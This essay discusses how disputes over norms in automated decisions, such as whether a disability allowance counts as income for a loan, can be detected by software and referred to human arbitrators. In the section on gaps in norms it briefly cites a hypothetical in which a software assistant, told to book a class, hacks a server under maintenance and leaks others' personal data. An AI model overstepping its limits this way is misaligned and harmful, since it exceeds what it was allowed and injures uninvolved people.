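# Human Arbitration of Disputes over Norms in Automated Decisions

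## Contested decisions and disputes over norms

An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or mainly by itself, either by applying written rules or by running a model trained on past cases. Banks use such software to refuse loans, public agencies to allocate benefits, and social media platforms to remove posts. The decision subject is the person or organisation the decision concerns. The operator is the body, such as a bank, that uses the system and answers for its decisions.

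Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that most so-called decision systems produce a recommendation, which an employee can follow or ignore. An employee who always follows it adds little, and a loan applicant whom the system recommends rejecting is still rejected.

A contest is a formal challenge in which the decision subject asks for a decision to be changed on the grounds that it is wrong or unjustified. European data-protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), writing about government agencies, define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision", so a complaints form that nobody reads would not qualify. They add that contests can also benefit the operator by exposing errors that run through a whole system.

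Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions broadly agreed that contestability protects individuals and needs the same processes as a challenge to a human decision, but they disagreed about what it is. Most came from universities and companies, so the sample underrepresented the people whom automated decisions affect most severely.

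A norm is a standard by which people judge a decision, such as a law, a contract term, a company policy or an ethical principle. When the two sides of a contest disagree about norms, an arbitrator has to settle the matter. An arbitrator here is any human with the authority to do so, such as a senior employee of the bank, an ombudsman or a judge. This person is only sometimes an arbitrator in the sense of arbitration law.

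### A loan case

In a hypothetical case, a bank's software refuses a loan to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. An applicant earns 2,000 a month in wages, receives a disability allowance of 600 and pays 900 a month on her debts. If only her wages count as income, her ratio is 900/2,000, or 45%, and the software refuses her. Counting the allowance as income lowers the ratio to 900/2,600, or 34.6%, and she gets the loan.

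The bank and the applicant agree on all of these numbers but disagree about whether "income" includes the allowance, and no further document about her finances will settle that question. Even a compromise would require choosing a norm. The ratio falls to exactly 40% once the bank counts 250 of the 600, so a policy of counting half the allowance would get her the loan, but a policy of counting a third would not.

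The applicant could also stop disputing whether her allowance is income and change her circumstances instead, by cutting her debt payments to 800 a month or earning 250 more. Computer scientists call this kind of advice recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Medding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which takes the decision as valid and looks for a way to change it, from a contest, which starts from the presumption that the decision may be incorrect. If the applicant follows the advice to earn more, she concedes that her allowance is not income.

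### The steps of a contest

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) sets out an idealised contest in six steps. The first is discovery, in which the decision subject learns that the system has issued a harmful decision. She may then ask for an explanation of why the system produced that output. In the third step, consideration, she uses the explanation and whatever else she can find, such as documentation or audits, to weigh whether a challenge is warranted. If she goes ahead with the challenge, she argues for changing the decision, using her own information and her own reading of it. The other side may reply with a justification, which gives normative reasons for letting the decision stand. In the last step, resolution, somebody adjudicates, and either the decision stands or the decision or the system is changed.

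In the loan case, the bank refuses the applicant, who asks why and learns that her ratio is 45%. She works out that the bank used 2,000 as her income, leaving out her allowance, and decides to contest the omission. She writes that the allowance is paid every month and that she can spend it on repayments. The bank replies that its limit exists to keep customers out of debt they cannot afford, and that the allowance is meant to cover the costs of a disability, so it is not free for repayments. Both arguments have some merit. Software could have handled every step so far, at least in form. Now someone has to make a ruling, which means deciding which argument wins and giving reasons.

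Diakopoulos describes all this as an argument between a person and an AI system. That is slightly odd, since the bank chose the policy and is responsible for it, whatever program delivers the reply. He also holds that AI systems cannot and should not arbitrate the argument themselves. The claim that they cannot is partly empirical, and the six steps alone do not establish it.

Many real disputes never get as far as an exchange of arguments. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which draws on a workshop with lawyers and their clients, describes letters that don't make clear what an agency has decided, and agencies that treat a system's inner workings as trade secrets. One participant with severe physical disabilities spoke about the difficulty of challenging the Idaho agency that administers Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, after it adopted an automated process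 for assessing need. Private operators can be just as hard to reach. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many of these users had trouble with the process. Often they found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some never got a reply.

Operators also push back against challenges. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces 43 real contests using media reports, court documents and official statements. Operators' responses included denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting the channels for complaint, defending the algorithm, withholding information, delaying, and making minor concessions. These responses often set off new challenges. Because the cases are well documented and mostly prominent, they are good evidence of how operators respond, but poor evidence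 of how often they do so.

The idealised sequence therefore depends on somebody having the power to make the operator explain itself and accept the result. Drawing on Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, Diakopoulos holds that an employee of the operator who adjudicates a dispute needs access to the normative reasons behind the output and the authority to act on them. An employee who has access but no authority can see that the applicant has a point but cannot change the decision.

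### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification identifies the norm that makes it right. For example, a lender explains a refusal by telling the applicant, "Your debt payments are 45% of your income." The lender justifies it by saying, "We do not lend above 40%, because our responsible-lending policy protects customers from unaffordable debt."

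Explaining how a model scored someone does little to justify the resulting decision, as a worked example from Tajouri and colleagues shows. A credit model gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. A standard technique called SHAP splits one applicant's score into a base value of 0.4, plus 0.2 for low income, plus 0.3 for two recent defaults, minus 0.1 for a stable job. The total is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the bank refuses her. She now knows exactly which facts counted against her and by how much, but not who set the threshold, why they set it there, or whether two defaults ought to weigh so heavily if a short illness caused them.

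The same paper illustrates a justification with a dialogue based on earlier work by Henin and Le Métayer. A lender refuses an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%, citing its credit policy and the national consumer-credit rules behind it. The applicant answers that he has just found a permanent job, which the lender should consider before applying the limit. The lender replies that the rule exists to prevent over-indebtedness and must apply equally to everyone. They are now arguing about whether a protective rule should allow an exception for someone whose situation has improved, rather than about how the software works.

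Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that decision subjects need justifications as well as explanations, because every automated decision involves someone's choice of policy. Some systems carry out rules officials had already written, as in software for welfare eligibility. Others learn to imitate past human decisions, as in automated grading, and so absorb the earlier graders' standards. Others derive their own rules from data to meet a target chosen by a human, as in predictive policing. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. A jobseeker may well ask which ethical principles guided its development, and a list of feature weights would not answer that question. The work is a position paper and does not test its claims on decision subjects,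 though the argument about embedded choices does not need an experiment.

Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct does more for contestability than openness about its inner workings. This seems right for the argument stage but too strong for earlier stages. The loan applicant learned from a plain explanation that the bank had left out her allowance, and without that explanation she would not have known which norm to challenge.

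### Disputes about data, prediction and norms

Diakopoulos notes that a person can challenge the explanation of a decision on epistemic grounds, because the facts are wrong, or its justification on normative grounds. It helps to divide epistemic disputes further, because different things settle them.

Suppose the bank's records show debt payments of 900, but the applicant has paid off one loan and now pays 700. Her ratio is then 35% even on wages alone. This is a dispute about data, and a bank statement settles it. Now suppose the bank uses a trained model instead of a fixed ratio, and the model estimates her chance of default at 20%, which she thinks is far too high. This is a dispute about prediction. A better model, more evidence about her, or several years of waiting to see whether she pays might settle it. In the original case, the records are right and nobody has predicted anything,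 so the dispute is over norms. It ends when someone with authority decides it or when one side gives way.

In practice, a dispute over norms can be hard to distinguish from a data error because the two can look identical. Suppose an applicant's file at a bank lists her "monthly income" as 2,000, and she reports this as a mistake. A clerk or a program compares the entry with her payslip, finds 2,000 on both and closes the complaint. The entry is correct under the bank's definition of income but wrong under hers, and checking it against documents cannot reveal that disagreement.

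Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, explains where such norms lie. Some lie in the selection and construction of features, the measured properties from which a system works. Others lie in the rules that turn a result into a consequence, such as what score is enough for a loan and, above all, why. In the loan case, the definition of income belongs with the features and the 40% limit with the rules. People tend to look for policy in the limit, but the applicant's whole case depends on the definition.

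### Five kinds of dispute over norms

The parties can disagree about norms in five ways. The loan case can involve any of them, depending on what the bank's policy contains.

| What the parties disagree about | A version of the loan case |
|---|---|
| Which norm applies | The bank has one policy for wage earners and another for people who receive benefits. The applicant is both. |
| What a vague norm means | The policy says "income" and does not define it. |
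| Which of two norms prevails | The policy defines income as wages. A rule against discrimination forbids the bank to put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. |
| What to do where no norm fits | The allowance ends in 18 months unless the agency renews it, the loan runs for five years, and no policy covers income with an end date. |
| Whether the norm is acceptable | Both sides accept that the ratio is 45%. The applicant says that a 40% limit is too strict for someone with few other expenses. |

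In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about a discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. That was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. The dispute, which went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, was over whether the airline's actual terms or the chatbot's statement governed the sale. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay.

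Rules about speech are often vague. A platform may forbid abusive posts, but users will disagree about which posts are abusive. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) argue in *Speech Contestation by Design* that societies need a space to negotiate the boundaries of free speech, and that automated filtering removes it. Filtering a post applies an interpretation of the rule that nobody has had to defend to the person who wrote the post.

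Clear norms can also conflict. Diakopoulos gives the example of a fair-lending norm that might override a bank policy based only on a debt-to-income threshold. If one norm is a statute and the other a company policy, the statute wins and the dispute ends quickly. Conflicts between norms of equal rank are much harder to resolve, and formal methods for ranking the norms are of limited help.

Other disputes arise from gaps in the norms, where neither side has a rule to rely on. AIhub uses the term "normative lacunae" for gaps in the legal and ethical norms that apply to autonomous systems. The Business Times gives an example in which a user tells a software assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. Those people want to know who owes them compensation.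 The usual questions about who should have taken care, and towards whom, are hard to apply when the model's developer has never heard of the company whose server the assistant hacked. An arbitrator who faces a gap has to extend an existing norm or make a new one, and not every arbitrator is allowed to do that.

Finally, someone may understand the norm, agree that it applies, and reject it. Pi and colleagues cite the British students who forced the withdrawal of the algorithm that graded their A-levels, the school-leaving qualifications that universities use to admit applicants. Correcting individual grades would have left the algorithm in place. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a student accused of cheating who may admit that he used generative AI in an exam but argue that a school should not penalise it. He might instead accept the ban but object that the school's detection threshold puts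 too many innocent students at risk of accusation. An employee whose job is to apply the policy can rarely grant either request.

A single contest can take several of these forms in turn. The applicant says that "income" is vague, and the bank produces an internal manual that defines it as wages. She then says that discrimination law overrides the manual. If the bank's lawyers show that the law exempts lenders, she can still say that the definition is unfair. The facts stay the same, but each of her arguments requires an arbitrator with more authority than the last.

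### What better data and better models can correct

Freiesleben and colleagues give formal definitions that show how far improvements in data and modelling can go. They start from a true outcome $y$, a fact about the person that the operator wants to know and cannot observe. For a lender it is whether she will repay: 1 if she will, 0 if she will not. The ideal decision simply matches that fact:

$$d^* = y$$

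They call this decision "normatively correct". The bank cannot know the future, so it uses features $x$, such as salary and existing debts, and sets a risk threshold $\tau$. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a person with those features repays. The "epistemically correct" decision is to lend if $p(x) > \tau$ and otherwise to refuse. But the bank does not know $p$ either, so it uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$ and its own records $\tilde{x}$, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is to lend if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$.

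Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.90. One applicant's features warrant a probability of 0.93, but the model gives her 0.87 and the bank refuses her, which is epistemically incorrect. Another applicant's features warrant 0.85, the model gives 0.85, and the bank refuses him too, although he would have repaid every instalment. His refusal is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The bank knew it would turn away some people like him and accepted this when it chose 0.90. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting this level of risk an ethical decision.

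In this paper, a decision is "normatively contestable" when it misjudges the true outcome, meaning that the actual decision differs from $d^*$. The operator's norms are not in question under this definition. Its "ethical principles" are whatever maxims it has committed itself to, morally justified or not, and the paper expressly sets aside challenges to them. A dispute over whether a disability allowance is income is therefore not a case of normative contestability in this sense, although it is normative in the ordinary sense.

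Within those limits, popular explanation techniques perform worse than their reputation suggests. Even when a person's intuitions about her case are sound, a conflict between them and the explanation proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, so the decision about her may still be right. Three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision by the operator's own standards.

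1. Wrong data. If the applicant proves that a recorded value is false, and the model would have decided the other way on the true value, the bank can keep its refusal only by doubting its own model.
2. Conflicting models. Many models can come out of the same training process with nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about one person. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse her and 30 approve. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so the chance that a model picked from this process misjudges her is about 30% or more. This assumes that the data about her are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.
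3. Overruling evidence. The applicant may bring information that the model never used. A student accused of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, adding evidence never raises the expected number of misjudged cases.

None of this settles the loan case. To use the first route, the applicant would have to prove that her true income is 2,600, which she cannot do until someone has defined income. Comparing models does not help, because every model trained on wages alone shares the bank's definition. The third route comes closest, because she could present the allowance as neglected evidence that she will repay. If the bank's only principle were to lend to people who will repay, she ought to win. But the bank also said it wanted to protect customers from debt they cannot afford, and she might pay every instalment on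 time by going without the care that the allowance is meant to buy. A correct forecast of repayment does not address that concern or settle whether it is the bank's business or hers.

If every record were correct and the model were perfect, so that $\tilde{x}$ equaled $x$ and $\hat{p}$ equaled $p$, the actual decision would by definition be the epistemically correct one. The bank's choices of threshold, features and outcome would be unchanged. If the lender also had perfect foresight, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the threshold would hardly matter, so disputes about acceptable risk would disappear. No lender has such foresight, and even with it, someone would still have to judge whether repayment is the right basis for the decision.

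Data can still bear on a dispute over norms. If the bank found that borrowers with allowances repay more reliably than their wages suggest, the applicant would have a much stronger, though not conclusive, argument. Predictive data could also be used against her. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a model can discriminate by relying on a protected attribute, such as disability, even when that attribute does predict the outcome. Bayamlıoğlu, borrowing from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, states the underlying principle that facts by themselves cannot provide reasons for action. A repayment statistic is a reason to lend only when combined with a norm about what lending is for.

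The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a creditworthy applicant tries to convince a bank that wants creditworthy customers. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. They also consider an older alternative, Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate, which does let people contest decisions by appeal to norms. They object to it on practical grounds, because the bank and the applicant would first have to agree on the complete logical specification of the norms and the ranking of arguments by strength that Algocate requires.

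## How far software can settle a dispute over norms

Before a program can apply a norm, someone has to write it in a form the program can check. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to do this for contested decisions. In some proposals, the operator fixes the norms before anyone complains. In others, the two sides introduce norms as they exchange arguments, and software works out which arguments survive. These methods can settle many disputes. But in the loan case, where the bank left the applicant's disability allowance out of her income, they all depend on a person choosing between two norms. They differ in whether anyone notices that choice.

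### The compliance contract

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, propose that every contestable system come with a formal specification of the constraints on each of its components. They call this the organisation's compliance contract, although it is a technical document that the organisation writes about its own system and no customer signs it. When someone contests a decision, the operator treats the complaint as a request to check whether the system kept to the specification in that case.

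In one example, Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt, and customers complained that the airline was abusing a monopoly. Lufthansa first told the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority replied that automation made no difference to its assessment. Airlines sell similar seats in price tiers and open a more expensive tier when the cheaper one is full. The authority cleared Lufthansa because the airline showed that its cheap tiers had sold out and that the price range of each tier was comparable to previous years' prices.

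An airline that wanted a compliance contract for such a system would go through four steps.

1. Elicitation. Developers and lawyers list the laws and standards that bind the system, here the rules on monopolies, consumer protection and discrimination.
2. Interpretation. They turn each abstract requirement into a concrete one that a computer can check.
3. Formalisation. They write the concrete norms in a rule-based language, so that a monitoring program can detect violations.
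4. Negotiation and validation. They discuss the draft with product managers, testers and legal experts inside the company and, where possible, with users and regulators outside it. If the regulator accepts the contract, proof that the system followed it is enough to dismiss a complaint.

In the interpretation step, "comparable to previous years' prices" becomes a numerical rule. A tier's fares must stay within 30% of an average that the airline calculates from the tier's prices on the same route and date in each of the past five years. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer this as a norm the company could set for itself.

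Suppose a tier cost 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 euros in the last five years. The average is 100, so the limit is 130, and a fare of 140 breaks the rule. If the average covers only the last three years, it is 110, the limit is 143, and the same fare complies. The word "comparable" gives no reason to prefer five years to three, or 30% to 20%. Read literally, the rule also forbids a fare of 65, which is 35% below the average, though few passengers would complain about it. A careful reviewer would catch the problem with discounts in the fourth step, but could not find the correct percentage by review, because somebody has to decide how much more a ticket may cost before the price becomes abusive.

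The company's own developers and lawyers decide how to interpret the norm, and by the time a passenger complains, their decision looks like a technical parameter. The paper calls for a procedure that establishes compliance "in a way that is not open to interpretation". The contract achieves this because the interpretation is finished before the passenger is involved. The proposal does make interpretation a separate step and recommends consulting users, but the passenger who complains will rarely have been among them.

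Once the contract exists, an operator with good records can replay a contested decision against it. The airline needs to know when its seats went on sale, when each tier sold out and what each tier cost over time. If the algorithm learns from new data, the operator has to examine the version that made the original decision. Where privacy rules or technical limits prevent detailed logs, the operator can run the decision again under the monitor and find some violations. It could also check every decision as it is made. Aler Tubella and colleagues think it may be cheaper to check only the contested ones and pay the sanctions when a violation turns up. That would leave people who never complain without a remedy.

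Suppose the bank in the loan case has a compliance contract. If the contract defines income as wages, the replay confirms the refusal. If the contract counts regular benefits and a programmer forgot to include them, the replay finds the violation and the applicant wins. The method is very good at catching software that departs from the operator's own rules, but it can't help an applicant who objects to the contract's definition of income, because it checks the decision against that definition.

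Inspecting the algorithm more thoroughly would not help her either. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for giving people access to evidence before litigation, mentions six platform cases that all failed on points of law despite full scrutiny of the algorithm. Six cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that a complainant can have the algorithm fully examined and still lose on the norm.

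Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best where regulation is very clear and concerns the behaviour of the system itself, with little dependence on the outside world. But disputes over norms mostly arise where regulation is unclear. The paper calls for real-world implementations but reports none.

### Tools that weigh arguments

A compliance contract checks the operator's conduct against one agreed set of norms. Other researchers have tried to let the two sides argue from norms that may conflict. Henin, who researched automated decisions at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, developed one such framework with his supervisor Daniel Le Métayer, published in 2021 as *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. Deciding which evidence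 counts for more then requires ranking the arguments by strength.

Freiesleben and colleagues object to Algocate's requirement for a complete specification of norms. Writing one would take a lot of work even in the loan case. Besides the disability allowance, the bank would have to classify overtime, tips, child maintenance, rent from a lodger, a scholarship and monthly gifts from a parent. It could shorten the work by adding a final clause under which nothing else counts as income. The specification would then be complete, but it would decide every unforeseen case against the applicant. The bank can therefore easily write a list that is complete in the logician's sense, but it would be hard to write one that both sides accept.

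Ranking the arguments raises the same difficulty. If a tool's designers rank the bank's credit policy above equal treatment, the refusal stands, and if they rank equal treatment higher, it is overturned. If they rank the two equally, neither side wins, and someone must have decided in advance whether a tie leaves the refusal in force or sends the case to a person.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, describe a feedback architecture that checks a system's decisions against norms through a formal dialogue. The operator's representative and the decision subject take turns to introduce arguments. The architecture treats both the algorithm and the organisation that uses it as a black box, so it needs only inputs and outputs. An operator could run it after a complaint or use it as a monitor that approves each decision. (Freiesleben and colleagues also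 mention a separate formalisation by Moreira and colleagues from the same year, which covers risk analysis and accountability as well as the reversal of decisions.)

The dialogue uses three kinds of argument. A supposition is a bare claim, such as "Your loan should be rejected." The other side can answer it by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking why. An association supports a claim with premises. In the paper's example, a lender tells a customer that he cannot have a youth loan because he is over 18, and the customer replies that he can because he is under 25 and unemployed. A perception rests directly on the inputs, such as a date of birth on an identity card. Suppositions are the weakest arguments and perceptions the strongest, and the context of the dispute determines the rest of the ranking. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of sufficiently strong arguments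 and fails if the decision subject does.

In the loan case, the bank's representative would first suppose that the refusal is right, and the applicant would suppose that it is wrong. The representative would then say that the applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of her income. She would dispute the premise about her income, and the representative would cite the wages-only policy and her payslip. She would reply that equal treatment requires the bank to count her allowance. This reply fits the paper's list of possible arguments, which includes the complaint that the operator "operationalised the norm incorrectly".

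Her reply contradicts the representative's conclusion, so under the rules of the dialogue it has to be stronger than the argument it answers. If the two are equally strong, she cannot extend the dialogue, and the bank wins. Favouring the bank in a tie may be defensible, since many procedures place the burden on the person who complains, but some discrimination laws shift the burden to the other side once a complainant has shown a disadvantage. Whoever designs the dialogue has to choose between these approaches, and that means choosing a norm.

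Dignum and colleagues accept that the parties may dispute whether one argument is stronger than another. They also say that automatic arbitration would require the institution to set a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that people could contest this list too. A dispute over a loan can thus become a dispute over the ranking of arguments, and then over the rules of the dialogue. They do not specify in their formal account where this ends. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no trial with decision subjects, though it cites a prototype arbitration system by Ioannou and Michael.

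### The loan case as an argumentation framework

These dialogues belong to a field called computational argumentation. The position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) argues that contestable systems need it. Dung introduced the field's basic model in 1995, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. In symbols,

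$$F = (\text{Args}, R)$$

where a pair $(a, b)$ in $R$ means that argument $a$ attacks argument $b$. The model ignores what the arguments are about and looks only at the pattern of attacks. The loan case has two arguments.

- **A:** The bank's policy counts only wages as income, so the ratio is 45% and the refusal stands.
- **B:** Equal treatment of disabled applicants requires the bank to count the allowance, so the ratio is 34.6% and the applicant gets the loan.

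Each contradicts the other, so the attacks run both ways:

$$\text{Args} = \{A, B\}, \qquad R = \{(A,B),\ (B,A)\}$$

A neutral observer must then decide which arguments to accept. Lars Bengel gives the standard definitions in his chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, and complete if it also contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.

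A program can find the grounded extension by accepting every unattacked argument, discarding the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeating this until nothing changes. In the loan case, it finds no argument to accept at the first step because A and B are both attacked. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and the program has to return "undecided".

The sets $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are also complete, since each argument counterattacks its only attacker. They represent the positions of the bank and the applicant, and each is coherent. The grounded extension contains only arguments that belong to every complete set, so it is empty here because these two sets share none. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* defines a decision as justified for an agent when the prevailing reasons support it, given that agent's attitudes and beliefs. By this definition, the refusal can be justified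 for the bank but not for the applicant.

A less cautious program could pick a side. Bengel describes a method, due to Thimm, that builds a position from the smallest non-empty admissible sets, each of which resolves one conflict. The method labels such a set "challenged" if another one attacks it. Both $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are challenged. A version of the method that avoids challenged sets stops at once, while a version that permits them has to choose one with no basis in the pattern of attacks. It could choose at random, and a language model could write a fluent reason for either choice.

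The result changes if B has priority over A. The attack from A then fails, which leaves only $R' = \{(B,A)\}$. Nothing attacks B any more, so the program accepts B, discards A and returns $\{B\}$, and the applicant gets her loan. If A had priority instead, she would lose just as clearly, so the outcome depends on where the priority comes from.

### Priority rules

Lawyers have three traditional rules for ranking conflicting norms. A higher norm prevails over a lower one, as a statute does over a company policy. A more specific norm prevails over a more general one, so a rule about student loans displaces a rule about loans in general. A later norm prevails over an earlier one, on the assumption that the lawmaker changed its mind.

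Programmers can encode all three, and the answer is often clear. If the bank's definition of income is only a company policy and a statute on equal treatment clearly requires the bank to count the allowance, the first rule gives B priority.

Suppose instead that the bank's definition comes from a 2022 consumer-credit statute, and that the equal-treatment statute dates from 2015. The two have the same rank, so the rule about higher norms does not settle the dispute. The rule about later norms favours the bank. The applicant invokes the rule about specific norms, because her statute deals specifically with disabled people. The bank answers that its own statute deals specifically with loans. Both descriptions are accurate. Lawyers commonly hold that an earlier specific law survives a later general one, but someone still has to decide which of these laws is the specific one.

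The dispute over priority can go into the framework as two further arguments.

- **C:** The equal-treatment statute is more specific, so it prevails.
- **D:** The credit statute is later, so it prevails.

One simple way to encode them is to let C attack A, let D attack B, and let C and D attack each other:

$$R = \{(A,B),\ (B,A),\ (C,A),\ (D,B),\ (C,D),\ (D,C)\}$$

Every argument again has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and the program returns "undecided". The priority rules have moved the disagreement from the allowance to the ranking of two statutes.

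Now suppose an arbitrator rules that the more specific statute prevails and that this is the equal-treatment statute. Call this ruling E. E attacks D, and nothing attacks E, so the program accepts E and discards D. That leaves C without a surviving attacker, so the program accepts C, discards A and accepts B. The grounded extension is $\{B, C, E\}$, and the applicant gets the loan. The arbitrator answered one question about priority, and the software derived the rest correctly. If the bank can appeal, the appeal attacks E and the case may become undecided again. Legal systems end this sequence by giving some person or body final authority, not by logic.

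Researchers have tried to make rankings less arbitrary by deriving them from the principles behind the norms. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) derives its preferences between arguments from priorities among those principles, then computes which arguments to accept. L-ASPIC, a framework in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), applies a similar method to the design of autonomous vehicles. In its example, a group of rules protecting human lives defeats an incompatible group protecting money "in many, but not all contexts", so somebody has to recognise the exceptions. In the loan case, the principles are protection from unaffordable debt and equal treatment of disabled people, and neither obviously takes priority.

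L-ASPIC also treats arguments that apply no norm as stronger than arguments that do, on the ground that beliefs about facts generally take precedence. Dignum and colleagues similarly treat perceptions as the strongest arguments. This ranking prevents either party from using a norm to override what a payslip shows, but it cannot decide between A and B, since both apply norms to the same payslip.

Courts also dispute which of them ranks higher. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) formalises the question of whether Germany's Federal Constitutional Court must follow the European Court of Justice. The paper writes each norm as a pair of a condition and what ought to be the case when that condition holds. One norm requires the German court to follow the European court in general. Another forbids it to do so when the European court has exceeded its powers. The outcome therefore depends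 on whether the European court has exceeded its powers, and to decide this the formalisation relies partly on the German court's own view that failing to assess adequacy is an error of method. A program can reason flawlessly from these norms, but the two courts could still disagree about which of them judges the limits of European power, and a set of norms that draws on one court's decisions already contains part of the answer.

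### Separating missing facts from unresolved norms

A program may return "undecided" because two norms conflict or because a bank statement is missing. The operator needs to know which, since a clerk can request a statement but usually has no authority to rank two statutes. Daphne Odekerken's handbook chapter covers justification, stability and relevance, three notions that help here.

In this technical sense, a claim's justification is whether the information available now leaves it accepted, rejected or undecided. This status is stable if no information that could still arrive would change it. A missing fact is relevant if learning it could help make the status stable. A program can therefore keep asking for relevant facts until the status is stable.

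In the loan case, the 40% limit lets the applicant owe up to 800 a month if only her wages count, or up to 1,040 if the allowance counts too.

| Monthly debt payments | Result if only wages count | Result if the allowance counts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| Above 800 and up to 1,040 | Refuse | Lend | Undecided |
| Above 1,040 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose the bank's file shows that a loan applicant has debt payments of 900, but she says that she has paid off one loan and her payments are now 700. The status is undecided, and it is unstable because a bank statement could settle the case. Her debt payments are therefore relevant, but her age is not, since no rule in this example uses it. If the statement shows 700, the bank lends, and nobody has to decide what "income" means. If it shows 900, the status is still undecided but now stable. No further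 fact that the program can use will change it, so the remaining disagreement is about norms and the case should go to an arbitrator.

Software can settle some contested decisions without settling the underlying dispute over norms. When every proposed reading of a norm leads to the same result, the parties don't need to resolve their disagreement. Among people with this applicant's wages and allowance, only those who owe between 800 and 1,040 a month need a ruling.

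The check depends on the quality of the list of facts and rules behind it. Suppose the equal-treatment statute lets a lender disadvantage disabled applicants if the lender has a good enough reason. Evidence about how often borrowers with allowances default could then affect the outcome. A program with no field for such evidence would classify the status as stable too early and refer the case with part of the evidence missing. A program with too many fields might keep requesting documents from the applicant without ever reaching stability. A program that tried every combination of unknown facts would also soon become slow, because twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in $2^{20}$ ways, more than a million.

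### "Undecided" as a trigger for referral

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts undecided cases in roughly this way. It helps law enforcement agencies check whether sharing or processing personal data complies with European law. An official describes the situation in a form, and the system applies three sets of rules. Applicability rules determine which legal articles cover the situation, compliance rules test it against those articles, and exception rules specify when one rule overrides another.

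The system has six possible outputs. Four are decisions that an action is obligatory, prohibited, permitted or optional, and the system shows the legal sources behind each. The other two are undecided results. A case is "indecisive" when no rule has produced an answer. The system then uses decision trees to work out which further information is most likely to lead to a conclusion, and asks the official for it. A case is "contradictory" when applicable rules give incompatible answers. The system records the conflict for an expert, who decides how to resolve it and updates the rules.

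This division of labour is sensible and gives "undecided" a practical use as the signal for a referral, but it needs some changes before it can handle disputes like the loan case. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues say that contradictory cases should not occur in principle. They allow that the law itself may be contradictory, but they expect the usual cause to be a wrongly encoded rule or a missing exception, so the expert's job is mainly to repair the rules. In the loan case, the programmers may have encoded both norms faithfully, and whoever resolves the conflict is ruling against either the bank or the applicant. Both should have a chance to present their arguments before the ruling.

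Gaps in the norms cause a different problem. Suppose the applicant's allowance ends before the loan does and no policy covers that situation. No rule produces an answer, so the system would treat the case as indecisive and ask for more information, although no information can help. A stability check would show that no possible answer from the applicant would trigger a rule. The operator should then stop asking her questions and find someone with authority to fill the gap.

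Combining the two approaches gives a workable procedure for referral. The software first runs the case under every reading and ranking of the norms that either side has proposed, then checks whether any relevant facts are missing.

| What the software finds | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All readings give the same result | Confirmed debt payments of 700 | Issue the decision |
| Readings give different results, and a missing fact could change that | Payments of 900 on file, 700 according to the applicant | Ask for a bank statement |
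| Readings give different results whatever the missing facts are | Confirmed payments of 900 | Refer the question of whether income includes the allowance |
| No norm applies whatever the missing facts are | The allowance ends before the loan does | Refer the gap to someone who may make a new norm |

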